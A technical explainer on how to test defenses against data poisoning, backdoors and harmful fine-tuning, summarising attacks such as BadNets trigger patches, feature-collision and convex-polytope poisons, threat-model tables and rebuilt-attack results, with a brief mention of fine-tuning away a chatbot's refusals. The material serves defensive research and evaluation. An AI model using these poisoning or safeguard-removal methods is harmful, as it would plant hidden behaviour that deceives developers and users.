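# Choosing the training setup in which to test defenses against data poisoning, backdoors and harmful fine-tuning

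## How training data is attacked and how training is changed to defend it

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. A backdoor is one such misbehavior. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, a signal chosen by the attacker. Then it gives the answer the attacker wants. In harmful fine-tuning, someone trains a finished model a little further on data that removes its safeguards.

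*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) points out that developers are exposed to poisoning because they collect text and images from anonymous sources on the web, where anyone can leave a corrupted file for a scraper to find. Poisoning has also happened outside the laboratory. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of the field, counts Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case. Microsoft designed Tay to learn language from its users, and it learned offensive statements from them. Most research, though, concerns image classifiers, where the basic ideas are easiest to see.

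### From a dataset to a trained classifier

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses a network that reads handwritten digits and is small enough to follow from start to finish. The training set is MNIST, a public collection of 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images, each labeled from 0 to 9. Whoever trains the network sets some images aside for testing and preprocesses the rest, which means putting them in a uniform format, for example by rescaling the pixel values. They may also augment the data with shifted or slightly rotated copies, so that the network does not depend on the exact position of a stroke.

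The network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers. The network here has two convolutional layers, which scan the image for small local shapes, and two fully connected layers, which combine those shapes into a score for each digit. Together, the layers have about 280,000 adjustable numbers, called weights. Initialization sets their starting values, which are either random or copied from a previously trained network. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. An optimizer takes the images in small batches and slightly adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The schedule sets the size of the adjustments (the learning rate), the number of images in a batch and the number of passes through the data (epochs). A stopping rule determines when training ends.

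Together, these choices make up the training pipeline, and the party that makes them is the trainer. The trainer looks for the weights Θ that minimize the sum of L(F_Θ(x), z) over all training images x and their labels z, where F_Θ is the network and L is the loss. Nobody can solve this exactly for a network of useful size, so optimizers find an approximate solution. Which one they find depends on the rest of the pipeline, so two trainers with the same data can end up with models that behave differently. The digit network of Gu and colleagues classified 99.5% of its test images correctly.

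### A patch that changes the answer

Gu and colleagues then put a backdoor into this network. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, in the bottom right corner of the image, which is always dark in MNIST. They stamped the trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies a false label and added them to the training set. For instance, to make the network classify a stamped 1 as a 5, they labeled every stamped 1 as a 5. Once the network has been trained on this mixture, an attacker can cause the same error by stamping the trigger on a new image.

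The single-pixel trigger worked for all 90 pairs of true digit and attacker's chosen digit. In the worst case, the network failed to give the attacker's answer on 0.09% of images with the trigger, and its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A user who checks such a model on clean test images sees nothing wrong. The attack also worked on photographs of American traffic signs, with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The poisoned detector classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on signs without the trigger was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data.

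Goldblum and colleagues explain that a network learns the trigger readily because the patch is the only thing in a picture of a 1 that supports the label 5. The network has to use the patch to lower the loss on that picture, and a fixed patch is easy to learn. In the digit network, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to detecting the trigger.

In some of the digit attacks, the training error did not settle until Gu and colleagues changed the learning rate and the batch size. They could do this because the attacker in their scenario also trains the model. Other researchers showed in the same year that the method also works for an attacker who has no access to the training process.

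Evaluators still use BadNets, despite its age. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) include it among the five attacks in their own experiments in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses. They also criticize the great majority of defense papers for testing only against "dirty-label" attacks like BadNets, in which the attacker controls the labels as well as the images.

### Poisons without a trigger

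A backdoor requires the attacker to alter the input at test time, which may be impossible. In targeted poisoning, the attacker instead picks one existing image and poisons the training data so that the trained model misclassifies the unaltered image.

The best-known early method comes from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*. Suppose the attacker wants a certain photograph of an airplane, the target t, to come out as a frog. They take an ordinary photograph of a frog, the base b, and search for an image x that makes this quantity as small as possible:

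‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the image's features, the numbers the network computes in its second-to-last layer. The left-hand term pulls the altered frog's features towards the airplane's, the right-hand term keeps its pixels close to the original frog's, and β sets the balance between the two. The result still looks like a frog, and a careful human labeler will label it as one. This makes it a clean-label poison, meaning the attacker needs no influence over the labels and can just post the image online. During training, the network shifts the boundary between its classes to put the poison among the frogs, and it may then classify the airplane as a frog too, because the airplane has nearly the same features.

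Shafahi and colleagues tried the method under two quite different training pipelines.

| | Only the last layer trained | All layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Network | InceptionV3 | scaled-down AlexNet |
| Training images | 900 dogs and 900 fish from ImageNet | CIFAR-10, small color images in ten classes |
| Starting weights | pre-trained; last layer random | pre-trained |
| Optimizer and learning rate | Adam, 0.01 | Adam, 0.0000185 |
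| Epochs | 100 | 10 |
| Poisons per attack | 1 | about 50 |
| Attack success rate | 100% | up to 60% |

When all layers could change, a single poison barely moved the class boundary. Instead, the network adjusted its early layers, which put the poison's features back among those of other frogs. The attack needed many poisons and an additional technique called watermarking to succeed.

Goldblum and colleagues describe clean-label backdoor attacks, in which the attacker slightly distorts correctly labeled images to make them hard for the network to recognize, then adds the trigger so that the network relies on it. In what Cinà and colleagues call indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker instead wants the model to do badly on everything.

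The attacker needs a network to compute f in the formula above. Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the victim's model and its weights, which is plausible where the victim builds on a public pre-trained network. An attacker without that knowledge can train a substitute, called a surrogate model, on similar data, craft the poisons against it and hope that they also work on the victim's model. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) designs poisons to transfer in this way. *MetaPoison* (2020) also simulates the training. The attacker trains surrogates for a few steps, checks how they classify the target, adjusts the poisons and repeats, using surrogates at different stages of training so that the poisons do not depend on any one stage. MetaPoison was the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from random starting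 weights.

To make poisons of this kind, an attacker has to guess the victim's pipeline. If the guess is wrong, the poisons may have little effect. Goldblum and colleagues note that many published attacks weaken when the architecture, optimizer or augmentation differs from the original.

### Measuring an attack

Two figures describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended output.

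Suppose a test set has 10,000 images of digits, 1,000 of each, and a backdoor is meant to make the model read any image stamped with a trigger as a 5. The model reads 9,900 of the unstamped images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 99%. The evaluator then stamps the trigger on the 9,000 images that don't show a 5, because the model could answer "5" on a real 5 without the backdoor. The model answers "5" on 8,550 of the stamped images, so the attack success rate is 95%. If a defense cuts that rate to 2% but also lowers clean accuracy to 80%, few people would want to use it.

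Targeted poisoning tries to make a model misclassify one particular image, so its success rate is the percentage of attempts that succeed. For each attempt, the evaluator picks a new target, crafts the poisons, trains a model and checks how it classifies the target. Repeating this takes a lot of compute. The 100% in the table comes from 1,099 separate training runs, which were feasible because each trained only one layer.

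### Where defenses act

Abad and colleagues sort defenses by whether they act before, during or after training. Before training, a defender can look for poisoned examples and remove them. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defenses, mentions a method that uses a language model to find images whose content does not fit their label. After training, the defender can work on the finished model, for instance by pruning the neurons that seem most closely tied to the backdoor. Nearly 60% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues review act after training, and 33% act during it.

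Anti-backdoor learning is a typical defense that acts during training. Networks tend to fit stamped images sooner than ordinary ones because the trigger is easy to learn. The trainer therefore tracks the loss on each image through the early epochs, then trains the network to unlearn the images whose loss drops suspiciously fast. A method called DBD, which Wu and colleagues also describe, first trains the body of the network without labels, so that false labels cannot make the network group the stamped images together. The trainer then introduces the labels and uses the loss to identify suspect images. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and takes a majority vote, so a few poisoned examples can corrupt only a few of the votes.

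The stages overlap. Abad and colleagues list augmentation, a robust architecture and a secure initialization as measures taken before training, but all three are parts of the training pipeline. The term "training-time defense" also covers them, since it means any defense that acts through the training process rather than by inspecting the finished model or its inputs.

### Two tests of a training-time defense

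Testing a defense that acts after training is fairly simple. With pruning, for example, the evaluator measures the attack success rate on a backdoored model, prunes neurons and measures again. Only the pruning changed the model between the two measurements, so the difference is due to the pruning.

With a training-time defense, there is no model from before the defense to compare with. The evaluator has to train a new one, and the defense changes the conditions under which the attack was originally measured. DBD, for example, replaces the loss function and the order of training. Researchers also tend to build their defense into their own pipeline, with a different architecture, different augmentation and a longer schedule, none of which is part of the defense.

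To separate a defense's effect from the effect of moving an attack to a new pipeline, an evaluator needs to test the attack on the undefended counterpart, which is the same pipeline with only the defense removed. In an invented example, an attack succeeds 90% of the time in the original experiments, 25% of the time in the undefended counterpart, and 10% of the time in the defended pipeline. The defense accounts for 15 points of the 80-point drop, and the other 65 were lost because the attack did not suit the new pipeline.

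One of two ways to run the test is in the defended pipeline, where the evaluator feeds the poisoned data into the training process that the defender would really use, including the defense, and measures the resulting model. This shows whether a model trained that way resists that attack, but the model may resist it for reasons that have little to do with the defense. An attacker who learns about the pipeline may also be able to make better poisons for it.

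The other option is to test in the original attack setup. The evaluator keeps the original architecture, optimizer, schedule and other settings, and adds the defense with as few changes as possible. This shows whether the defense can stop the attack under conditions where the attack is known to work. The drawback is that the setup may be one that no defender would choose, perhaps a small network from 2017 with hardly any augmentation. Some defenses also replace so much of the training that little of the original setup remains.

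The choice of training setup matters because Abad and colleagues, who ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defenses, found that effectiveness varied substantially from one evaluation setup to another. A company that trains its own classifier on scraped photographs mostly needs to know how well a defense works in its own pipeline. A researcher who claims that a new loss function removes backdoors needs an attack that still works in the test setup just before the loss function is added.

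## Deciding whose training procedure the test should use

An evaluator needs to know who will train the model before choosing between the defended pipeline and the original attack setup. The answer belongs in the threat model, a statement of what each party wants, knows and can change. A threat model written in a sentence or two easily leaves something out. For example, "The attacker poisons 1% of the training set" doesn't specify whether the attacker also chooses the labels, knows the learning rate or can guess which pre-trained network the victim will start from.

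### The table of control

A table makes gaps like these easier to spot. The one below is for a company that trains a traffic-sign classifier on photographs from the web, a few of which come from an attacker. Each row is something that somebody has to supply or decide to produce the model, and the columns show what each party can change and what it knows. The row for optimizer and schedule also covers the other training settings, such as augmentation and the stopping rule.

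| | Company can change | Company knows | Attacker can change | Attacker may know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | yes, by filtering | all images, but not which are poisoned | a small share of the images | its own images and other public ones |
| Labels | yes, by relabeling | all labels, but not which are false | labels of its own images, unless the company does the labeling | how the company labels |
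| Architecture | yes | yes | no | yes, if it is a standard network |
| Initialization | yes | yes | no | yes, if the company starts from public weights |
| Loss | yes | yes | no | yes, if the company has published it |
| Optimizer and schedule | yes | yes | no | in part |
| Clean validation data | yes | yes | no | no |
| Final weights | yes | yes | no | no, but it may be able to query the model |

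Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) use a similar threat model in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* to test defenses against several backdoors at once. The attackers can view and modify part of the dataset. The defender controls training completely and has 250 images it knows are clean.

The evaluator should write down how much clean validation data is available, because defenses differ in how much they need. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) repair backdoored models with trusted images equal to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet. A company with no trusted images could not use their method.

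### Knowing a pipeline and controlling it

In the company's table, the attacker can't change anything below the first two rows, but it may know a good deal about those rows. An attacker who knows the pipeline can build a copy of it, try out poisons in private and post only the ones that work. An attacker who controls the pipeline can also change the loss or write the backdoor directly into the weights. A training-time defense might well hold against someone who only knows about it, but it is useless against someone who runs the training, because that person can leave it out.

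A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Cinà and colleagues note in their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* that white-box attacks are not always realistic but are useful for evaluating defenses because they show the worst case. They also consider whether the attacker knows the test inputs in advance, which earlier work had not spelled out. In targeted poisoning, the attacker needs the target photograph, and the poison will probably not work on other pictures of the same kind of object.

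The attacks in the previous section show that an attacker can know a lot about the victim's model without having much control over its training. Shafahi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's network, including its weights, but can only add images to the training set. Gu and colleagues assume an attacker who does the training. An evaluator who calls both of these "strong attackers" and tests them in the same way overlooks the difference between knowledge and control, which is the distinction that matters most for a training-time defense.

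### What published threat models record

Several groups have proposed schemes for describing threat models, which divide up control in different ways. Cinà and colleagues describe the defender by four things: access to the training data (which may contain poison), access to a separate clean validation set, control over the training procedure, and control over the model's parameters. Anti-backdoor learning, for instance, requires control over the training procedure, while pruning requires only control over the parameters. The scheme is useful for determining which defenses a given party can use, but it is coarse on training because it treats the architecture, initialization, loss, optimizer and schedule as one item. For example, a firm that downloads a network and trains only its last layer controls the optimizer, but most of the weights came from someone else.

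In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues divide attacks into two groups. In a data-only attack, the attacker can manipulate only the training data. In a training-controlled attack, the attacker also runs the training and can learn the trigger and the weights together. Of the 20 attacks they implement, they mark 12 as data-only, 7 as training-controlled and 1 as both. A defender facing a data-only attack receives a poisoned dataset and can run a training-time defense on it. A training-controlled attack produces a finished model, so benchmarks need a workaround to test a training-time defense against it.

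Lukas and Kerschbaum write their threat model as a security game, a format familiar from cryptography in which the parties move in a fixed order and a formula decides the outcome. It goes as follows:

1. The attacker receives m images and returns poisoned versions. In a clean-label attack the defender obtains correct labels for them, and otherwise the attacker supplies the labels.
2. The defender mixes these with n clean images and may filter or augment the result.
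3. The defender trains a model, repairs it with r trusted images and deploys it.
4. Fresh images, with and without the trigger, give the model's clean accuracy and the attack success rate.

They define a defense's effectiveness as the expected value of clean accuracy minus attack success rate. A model with 92% clean accuracy and a 5% attack success rate would score 0.87. Resetting all the weights would remove the backdoor, but the score would be poor because the model could no longer classify anything.

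The order of moves in the game shows who trains the model, but not whether the attacker knows the training algorithm. An evaluator has to state that separately, because the attacker's procedure takes only images and their true labels as inputs. Lukas and Kerschbaum also build an attack for someone who can set the model's parameters, in which only a small subset of the parameters carries the backdoor. They find that this attacker can make a backdoor that is harder to remove and detect than one from poisoned data.

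The longest list of attacker capabilities is in *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), the March 2025 edition of the AI 100-2 taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. NIST plans to update the taxonomy every year, so anyone who cites it should give the edition. For predictive models such as classifiers, it names six capabilities:

- control over part of the training data
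- control over the model's parameters
- control over test inputs, which a backdoor attacker needs in order to apply the trigger
- a "label limit", which restricts the attacker's control over labels
- control over source code
- the ability to query the model.

Control over source code doesn't fit neatly into any row of the company's table. NIST gives the example of an attacker who modifies the random number generator or a third-party library. The company would still believe, wrongly, that it had chosen the initialization and the loss. Alex and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the victim trains with its own well-tested code. Other evaluators who put "no" in the attacker's column for these rows make the same assumption and should state it.

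The taxonomy also separates what an attacker knows from what it can modify. An attacker who cannot modify the data, code or weights may still need access to them to mount a strong white-box attack. NIST's definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows which defense is in use.

For generative models such as chatbots, NIST uses "model control" to cover both a customer who changes a model through a public fine-tuning service and someone who downloads the weights and changes them directly. Both can remove a model's refusal behavior, but the customer has to work within whatever training procedure the provider offers.

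These schemes sometimes classify the same attack differently. Cinà and colleagues list BadNets under outsourced training because that was the scenario Gu and colleagues described. Wu and colleagues list it as data-only because it needs only altered images and labels. They classify WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, as training-controlled, but *Pick your Poison* includes it among data poisoning attacks. An evaluator therefore can't rely on an attack's listed category alone. If the experiment uses WaNet's warped images without its training procedure, the table should show an attacker who controls only data, and the result applies only to that attacker.

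### Five cases

The next table shows who controls each row in five common situations. It uses "opponent" instead of "attacker" for the party the defender worries about, because someone who trains on published data without permission is not attacking a model.

| | Training on scraped data | Outsourced training | Hosted fine-tuning | Published weights | Published data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | company | client | model provider | developer | data owner |
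| Opponent | someone who posts data | contractor | customer | anyone who downloads the model | anyone who trains without permission |
| Data | company, except for the opponent's share | contractor, who can alter what the client sent | customer | downloader | owner before release, trainer afterwards |
| Labels | company or opponent | contractor | customer | downloader | trainer |
| Architecture | company | contractor | provider | downloader, starting from the developer's | trainer |
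| Initialization | company | contractor | provider | developer supplies it, downloader can edit it | trainer |
| Loss | company | contractor | provider | downloader | trainer |
| Optimizer and schedule | company | contractor | provider, perhaps with options for the customer | downloader | trainer |
| Clean validation data | company | client | provider | each has its own | trainer |
| Final weights | company | client, after delivery | provider | downloader | trainer |
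| What the opponent knows | possibly much of the pipeline | everything except the client's validation data | its own data and the model's answers | the released weights and anything published about the defense | the released data and anything published about the defense |

When a company trains on scraped data, it controls the training, and an attacker can influence only the dataset. That influence can begin after the dataset has been compiled. NIST describes datasets that are lists of web addresses, where an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. The company would then download images that the compiler of the list never saw.

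Outsourcing gives the opponent far more control over training. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes a client who sends a contractor the training set, architecture, hyperparameters and stopping conditions. A dishonest contractor can ignore these instructions, and the client can only check the returned model on test data the contractor has never seen. This check catches a model that performs badly on everything, but it misses backdoors and would also miss attacks that preserve accuracy while making the model slower or increasing its energy consumption.

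The client could include a training-time defense in the order, but this would only help if the contractor is honest and the poison came from somewhere else. The contractor would then run the client's procedure, so the client can test the defense in that procedure. If the client suspects the contractor, it needs a defense that works on a finished model. An evaluator can't tell which of these to test from a threat model described only as "outsourced training".

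In hosted fine-tuning, the provider runs the training, but the data come from a customer who may want to remove the model's safeguards. The provider can therefore build a defense into the training loss or schedule and know it will run. The customer may not know how the procedure works, but can upload a dataset, query the resulting model and try again with different data. If the service lets customers set options such as the number of epochs, the provider has to test the settings a hostile customer would choose as well as the defaults.

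Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune the model. The developer can defend it only through the weights themselves, for example by training the model in a way that makes its safeguards harder to remove. A downloader can choose any data, loss and learning rate, and can study how the defense works before choosing them. Experiments on such models therefore have to try many fine-tuning procedures, including ones the developer would never use.

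Someone who publishes data has even less control over training. The owner of a set of photographs can alter them before release so that models trained on them perform badly. Researchers call these altered photographs unlearnable examples. Whoever collects them can then crop or compress them, mix them with other pictures, relabel them and train any network on them. The owner therefore has no reason to assume a particular pipeline, and tests of these methods have to vary the training too.

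A single model can fall under more than one of these headings. NIST points out that with generative models, different organizations often carry out data collection, training and deployment. A firm might download someone else's model, fine-tune it on scraped text and then offer fine-tuning to its own customers. The firm would need a separate table for each training run, since it can't learn what a later customer can do by testing a defense in its own run.

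### Test under the trainer's procedure

The five cases lead to the rule that a security claim should be tested under the training procedure of whoever will run the training. Such a claim is a prediction about a model that has yet to be trained, and that model will depend on the pipeline as well as the data.

A little notation makes this more exact. Let s(P, D) be the attack success rate of the model that comes out of pipeline P when it is trained on dataset D. The company in the first case chooses P. The attacker can choose D from some set 𝒟, which contains, say, every version of the dataset in which 1% of the images are the attacker's. The company wants to be able to claim that

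max s(P, D) over all D in 𝒟

is small. P is fixed in this expression because the company fixes it. The original attack setup, P₀, doesn't appear at all. The company could measure s(P₀, D) and get 5% or 95%, and neither figure would put a limit on s(P, D).

A developer who publishes weights needs a different claim. The downloader chooses both the pipeline and the data, so the maximum has to run over P as well:

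max s(P, D) over every P and D the downloader could use.

Here, an attack's original setup counts as one of the procedures a downloader could use. For published data, the owner has already chosen the altered images and wants an unauthorized model's accuracy to stay low under every pipeline a trainer might reasonably try.

The attacker's knowledge affects the choice of D. An attacker who doesn't know P has to design the poison against a substitute pipeline P′, and the result can't be worse for the company than the most effective poison against P. A test with an uninformed attacker may therefore understate the danger from an informed one. No evaluator can try every dataset in 𝒟, so a test measures the success rate of only the attacks someone thought of, and the true maximum may be higher.

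### Arguments for the defended pipeline

The main argument for testing in the defended pipeline is that the defender chooses it. Alex and colleagues evaluate defenses this way. They train every model with one recipe, which attackers must accept: a 50-layer ResNet-50 network, the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 0.001 and normally 100 epochs. If a company's pipeline happens to make an attack fail, the company is safer, whatever the reason, and there is no point in switching to an older pipeline just to make the attack work.

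The argument holds when the defender trains the model, as with scraped data. It also holds for hosted fine-tuning, as long as the provider tests the options customers can choose. It fails for published weights and published data, because other people might use many different pipelines. It also assumes that the experiment uses the defender's actual pipeline. If the experiment used a laboratory recipe for small images, a company would have to repeat the test with its own pipeline.

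Even then, a low attack success rate may be very weak evidence that the defense works. Alex and colleagues ran the single-pixel attack from BadNets on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. They raised the share of poisoned images to 4%, compared with 1% on CIFAR-10, to make the trigger easier to learn, but the attack still succeeded only 1% of the time with no defense, so every defense "trivially" passed. With Spectral Signatures, which discards the 15% of images with the most unusual activations inside the network, the attack succeeded 0.8% of the time.

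The pipeline no longer resisted the single-pixel attack when Alex and colleagues added several other attacks to the same dataset. The single-pixel attack then succeeded 93% of the time without a defense and 91% of the time with Spectral Signatures. They suspect that a larger patch in the same corner had trained the network to respond to that corner. The company in the example would have been right to record a low success rate for its pipeline, but wrong to attribute it to the defense or to rely on it once a second attacker had poisoned the data.

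### Arguments for the original attack setup

One reason to use the original attack setup is that it shows the attack at full strength, or at least at the strength its inventors reached. If the attack succeeds there, the evaluator also knows that the poisons were generated correctly.

However, some of that strength may come from conditions that the defender would never allow. Poisons of the Shafahi type work more easily if the victim keeps the network's feature extractor, the layers that turn an image into features, unchanged. Shafahi and colleagues had some success with all layers in training, but only with many more poisons, so *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* slightly overstates the case in saying that these poisons only work with an unchanged extractor. A company that trains all its layers learns little from a test in which a defense stops a single poison in a frozen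 network. If the attacker in the original experiments also adjusted the training, as Gu and colleagues did, copying those settings gives an attacker who can only change the data an unrealistic advantage.

An attack isn't necessarily strongest in its original training setup. Retuning the poisons for the defended pipeline may restore the attack's strength while still letting the defender choose the training procedure. This suits a security claim better than going back to the original settings.

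A second argument is that papers are easier to compare if they all test their defenses against an attack under the settings its authors used. Wu and colleagues also complain that varying threat models and settings have led to unfair comparisons and unreliable conclusions. But they choose a basic training setting for each network, without extra training tricks, and use it for all attacks and defenses. This lets them compare attacks with one another as well. They find, for instance, that most defenses remove BadNets easily, while Blended, an equally old attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, remains difficult. If each attack had been tested in its own original setup, readers couldn't tell whether Blended was the harder attack or just had more favorable settings.

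So comparing defenses calls for a shared setup, and the original one is only a candidate. But a defense's rank in a shared setup may not carry over to the model a company deploys. In BackdoorBench, one of the standard networks, PreAct-ResNet18, correctly classifies only 57.8% of test images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, even with no attack. A larger network, ViT-B/16, reaches 77.0%, so a company that cares about accuracy would probably not deploy the weaker one.

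The remaining argument is that people often adopt a defense without its full training procedure. They may unlearn suspicious images, for example, but keep their own network, optimizer and schedule. Alex and colleagues did something similar when they compared defenses. Anti-backdoor learning normally unlearns about 1% of the training images, but this was unstable in their tests, so they removed 15% of the images and retrained from scratch. For consistency, they adapted other defenses to remove images and retrain as well.

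With this version of anti-backdoor learning, an attack using a small checkerboard patch still succeeded 92.4% of the time on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.9% without a defense. On the traffic signs, the same version cut the patch attack's success rate from 90.4% to 2.0%. The two experiments differed in their images, batch size, augmentation and share of poisoned data, and Alex and colleagues don't isolate which of these mattered. Testing only on the traffic signs would not have revealed the failure on CIFAR-10.

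This is a good reason to test a defense outside the pipeline it came with, but a weaker reason to pick the original attack setup, because a user who borrows part of a defense will put it into their own pipeline, which is unlikely to match the attack's either. A developer who expects users to do this would learn more by adding the defense to several pipelines in current use and measuring each with and without it. The original attack setup can be one of them.

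## Measuring the attack before adding the defense

A low attack success rate in a defended pipeline means little until the evaluator knows how well the attack worked without the defense, which takes two measurements to establish.

The evaluator measures the attack twice before adding the defense. The first measurement rebuilds the attack in its original setup to check that it succeeds about as often as reported. If the reported success rate was 90% and the rebuilt attack gets 3%, the poisons probably contain a mistake, and a rate of 2% with a defense would be meaningless. The second measurement uses the same poisons in the new pipeline without the defense, to show how the pipeline itself affects the attack.

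It also helps to know how often the attack would "succeed" without any poison, because a network that misclassifies a quarter of its test images will give some targets the attacker's label by accident. Training another model on clean data and checking the same targets gives an estimate of this rate.

### Four attacks rebuilt

The two measurements can differ greatly, as Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues showed in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021). They rebuilt four attacks on image classifiers in settings close to the original ones, then varied the settings, aiming to change one component at a time. They used no defenses. Each of the main success rates comes from 100 trials, each with a randomly drawn pre-trained network, target image and set of images to poison.

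Two of the attacks have no trigger. Feature collision, from Shafahi and colleagues, gives a picture of a frog the features of a particular airplane. Convex polytope, from Zhu's paper on transferable poisons, surrounds the target with several poisons instead. The other two attacks are backdoors. The clean-label backdoor distorts correctly labeled images and then stamps a patch on them. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the poisons look like ordinary pictures but have the features of pictures with the patch, and the attacker uses the patch itself only at test time.

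All four baselines use CIFAR-10.

| | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 50 | 5 | 500 | 800 |
| Victim's network | small AlexNet | ResNet-18 | narrow ResNet | modified AlexNet |
| Starting weights | pre-trained | pre-trained | random | pre-trained |
| Layers the victim trains | all | last | all | last |
| Attack success rate | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |

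The rebuilt feature collision attack was stronger than the original. Shafahi and colleagues reported a success rate of at most 60% with about 50 poisons when the victim trained all layers. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained for 20 epochs instead of 10, at about the same learning rate, and used random pairs of classes. The class pairs don't explain the increase, because the rebuilt attack still succeeded 80% of the time when it only had to get airplanes classified as frogs. The longer training may be responsible, but they didn't test it separately. An evaluator should investigate a result well above the published one just as they would a result well below it, since either means that the copy differs from the original somewhere.

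### Why these poisons depend on the network

A feature collision poison x looks like a frog, but in the attacker's network f its features f(x) are close to f(t), those of the target airplane. Suppose the victim's network computes features g. Its last layer turns them into a score w·g(x) + c, and the network answers "frog" rather than "airplane" when the score is positive. The victim trains on x with the label "frog", which pushes the score of x above zero. The scores of the poison and the target can differ only by a limited amount:

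|w·g(x) − w·g(t)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖g(x) − g(t)‖

If the victim uses the attacker's network, g equals f and the right-hand side is tiny. The airplane then gets almost the same score as the poison and is classified as a frog. But the attacker made the distance small only in f. In a different network, the distance between g(x) and g(t) can be large, because x still has roughly the pixels of a frog. That network will probably place x among the other frogs, where it is one more correctly labeled training image and does no harm.

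The architecture, starting weights, pre-training data, optimizer and other parts of the pipeline can make g differ from f. Training all the layers can also do this, even if the victim starts from f.

Convex polytope relaxes the condition. The attacker makes several poisons x₁, …, x_J and chooses weights a₁, …, a_J, none of them negative and adding up to 1, so as to minimize

½ ‖f(t) − Σ aⱼ f(xⱼ)‖² / ‖f(t)‖²

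At zero, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features. The score of a weighted average is the weighted average of the scores:

w·Σ aⱼ f(xⱼ) + c = Σ aⱼ (w·f(xⱼ) + c)

So if the last layer gives every poison a positive score for "frog", it must give the target a positive score too. No single poison needs to match the target, which leaves some room for the victim's features to differ from the attacker's. But the target must still lie inside the region the poisons enclose, and nothing guarantees this in a network the attacker has never seen.

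Like feature collision, the hidden-trigger backdoor depends on matching features. The clean-label backdoor depends on this less, because the patch is in the training images and any network can learn it. In its original evaluation, poisons crafted on one network were used to attack another.

### What changed when the pipeline changed

The table gives the success rates that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured after each change, again with no defense.

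| | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Normalization and augmentation, with Adam | 42% | 37% | not tested | not tested |
| Normalization and augmentation, with SGD | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Features pre-trained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
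| Victim's architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is a simpler optimizer than Adam and was the usual choice for image classifiers at the time. Normalization rescales the pixel values, and augmentation here means random crops and horizontal flips.

Schwarzschild and colleagues give 19.09% for convex polytope with SGD and augmentation in their main text, but 12% in their appendix. The appendix figure is more likely to be right, because it fits the 76-point drop and the margin of error printed beside it, and 100 trials can't produce 19.09%.

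For some attacks, the SGD row also changes more than one variable. For feature collision, it adds normalization and augmentation to the pre-training and replaces the optimizer. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison, but feature collision did slightly better with SGD than with Adam once augmentation was added. Only convex polytope did worse with SGD, and that comparison is unclear because their list of pre-trained CIFAR-10 networks gives SGD as the optimizer for every ResNet-18.

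The evidence on augmentation is clearer because the hidden-trigger baseline already used SGD and normalization. Augmentation was the only addition, and attack success fell from 69% to 11%. For the clean-label backdoor, flips and crops may have moved the corner patch or cut it off during training. Augmentation and normalization together also raised ResNet-18's test accuracy from 87% to 95%, and with SGD added, they raised the small AlexNet's from 74% to 86%. Most people training a model would adopt these settings for the accuracy alone and weaken the attacks without meaning to.

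Feature collision almost stopped working when it was moved from AlexNet to ResNet-18. Convex polytope shows no change in that row only because its baseline already used ResNet-18.

Several of the original experiments oddly pre-trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned it on the same images with poisons mixed in. For the pre-training row, Schwarzschild and colleagues instead took features from networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Convex polytope rose to 100%. The other attacks fell below their baselines, but those baselines used other networks, while this test used ResNet-18 throughout. Feature collision and the hidden-trigger backdoor both did better here than in the row for ResNet-18 alone, so it is doubtful that the new pre-training data weakened them.

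In the last row, the attacker crafts the poisons on the baseline network and the victim trains a different one. This row comes closest to the measurement an evaluator needs, because it is the only one in which Schwarzschild and colleagues clearly reused the baseline poisons. They made new poisons for the networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100, and they don't say what they did for the SGD row. They probably made new ones for ResNet-18 too, because the hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 18% of the time there, compared with only 2% for baseline poisons on the same architecture. So a low success rate in the undefended counterpart may rise again if the attacker crafts poisons for it.

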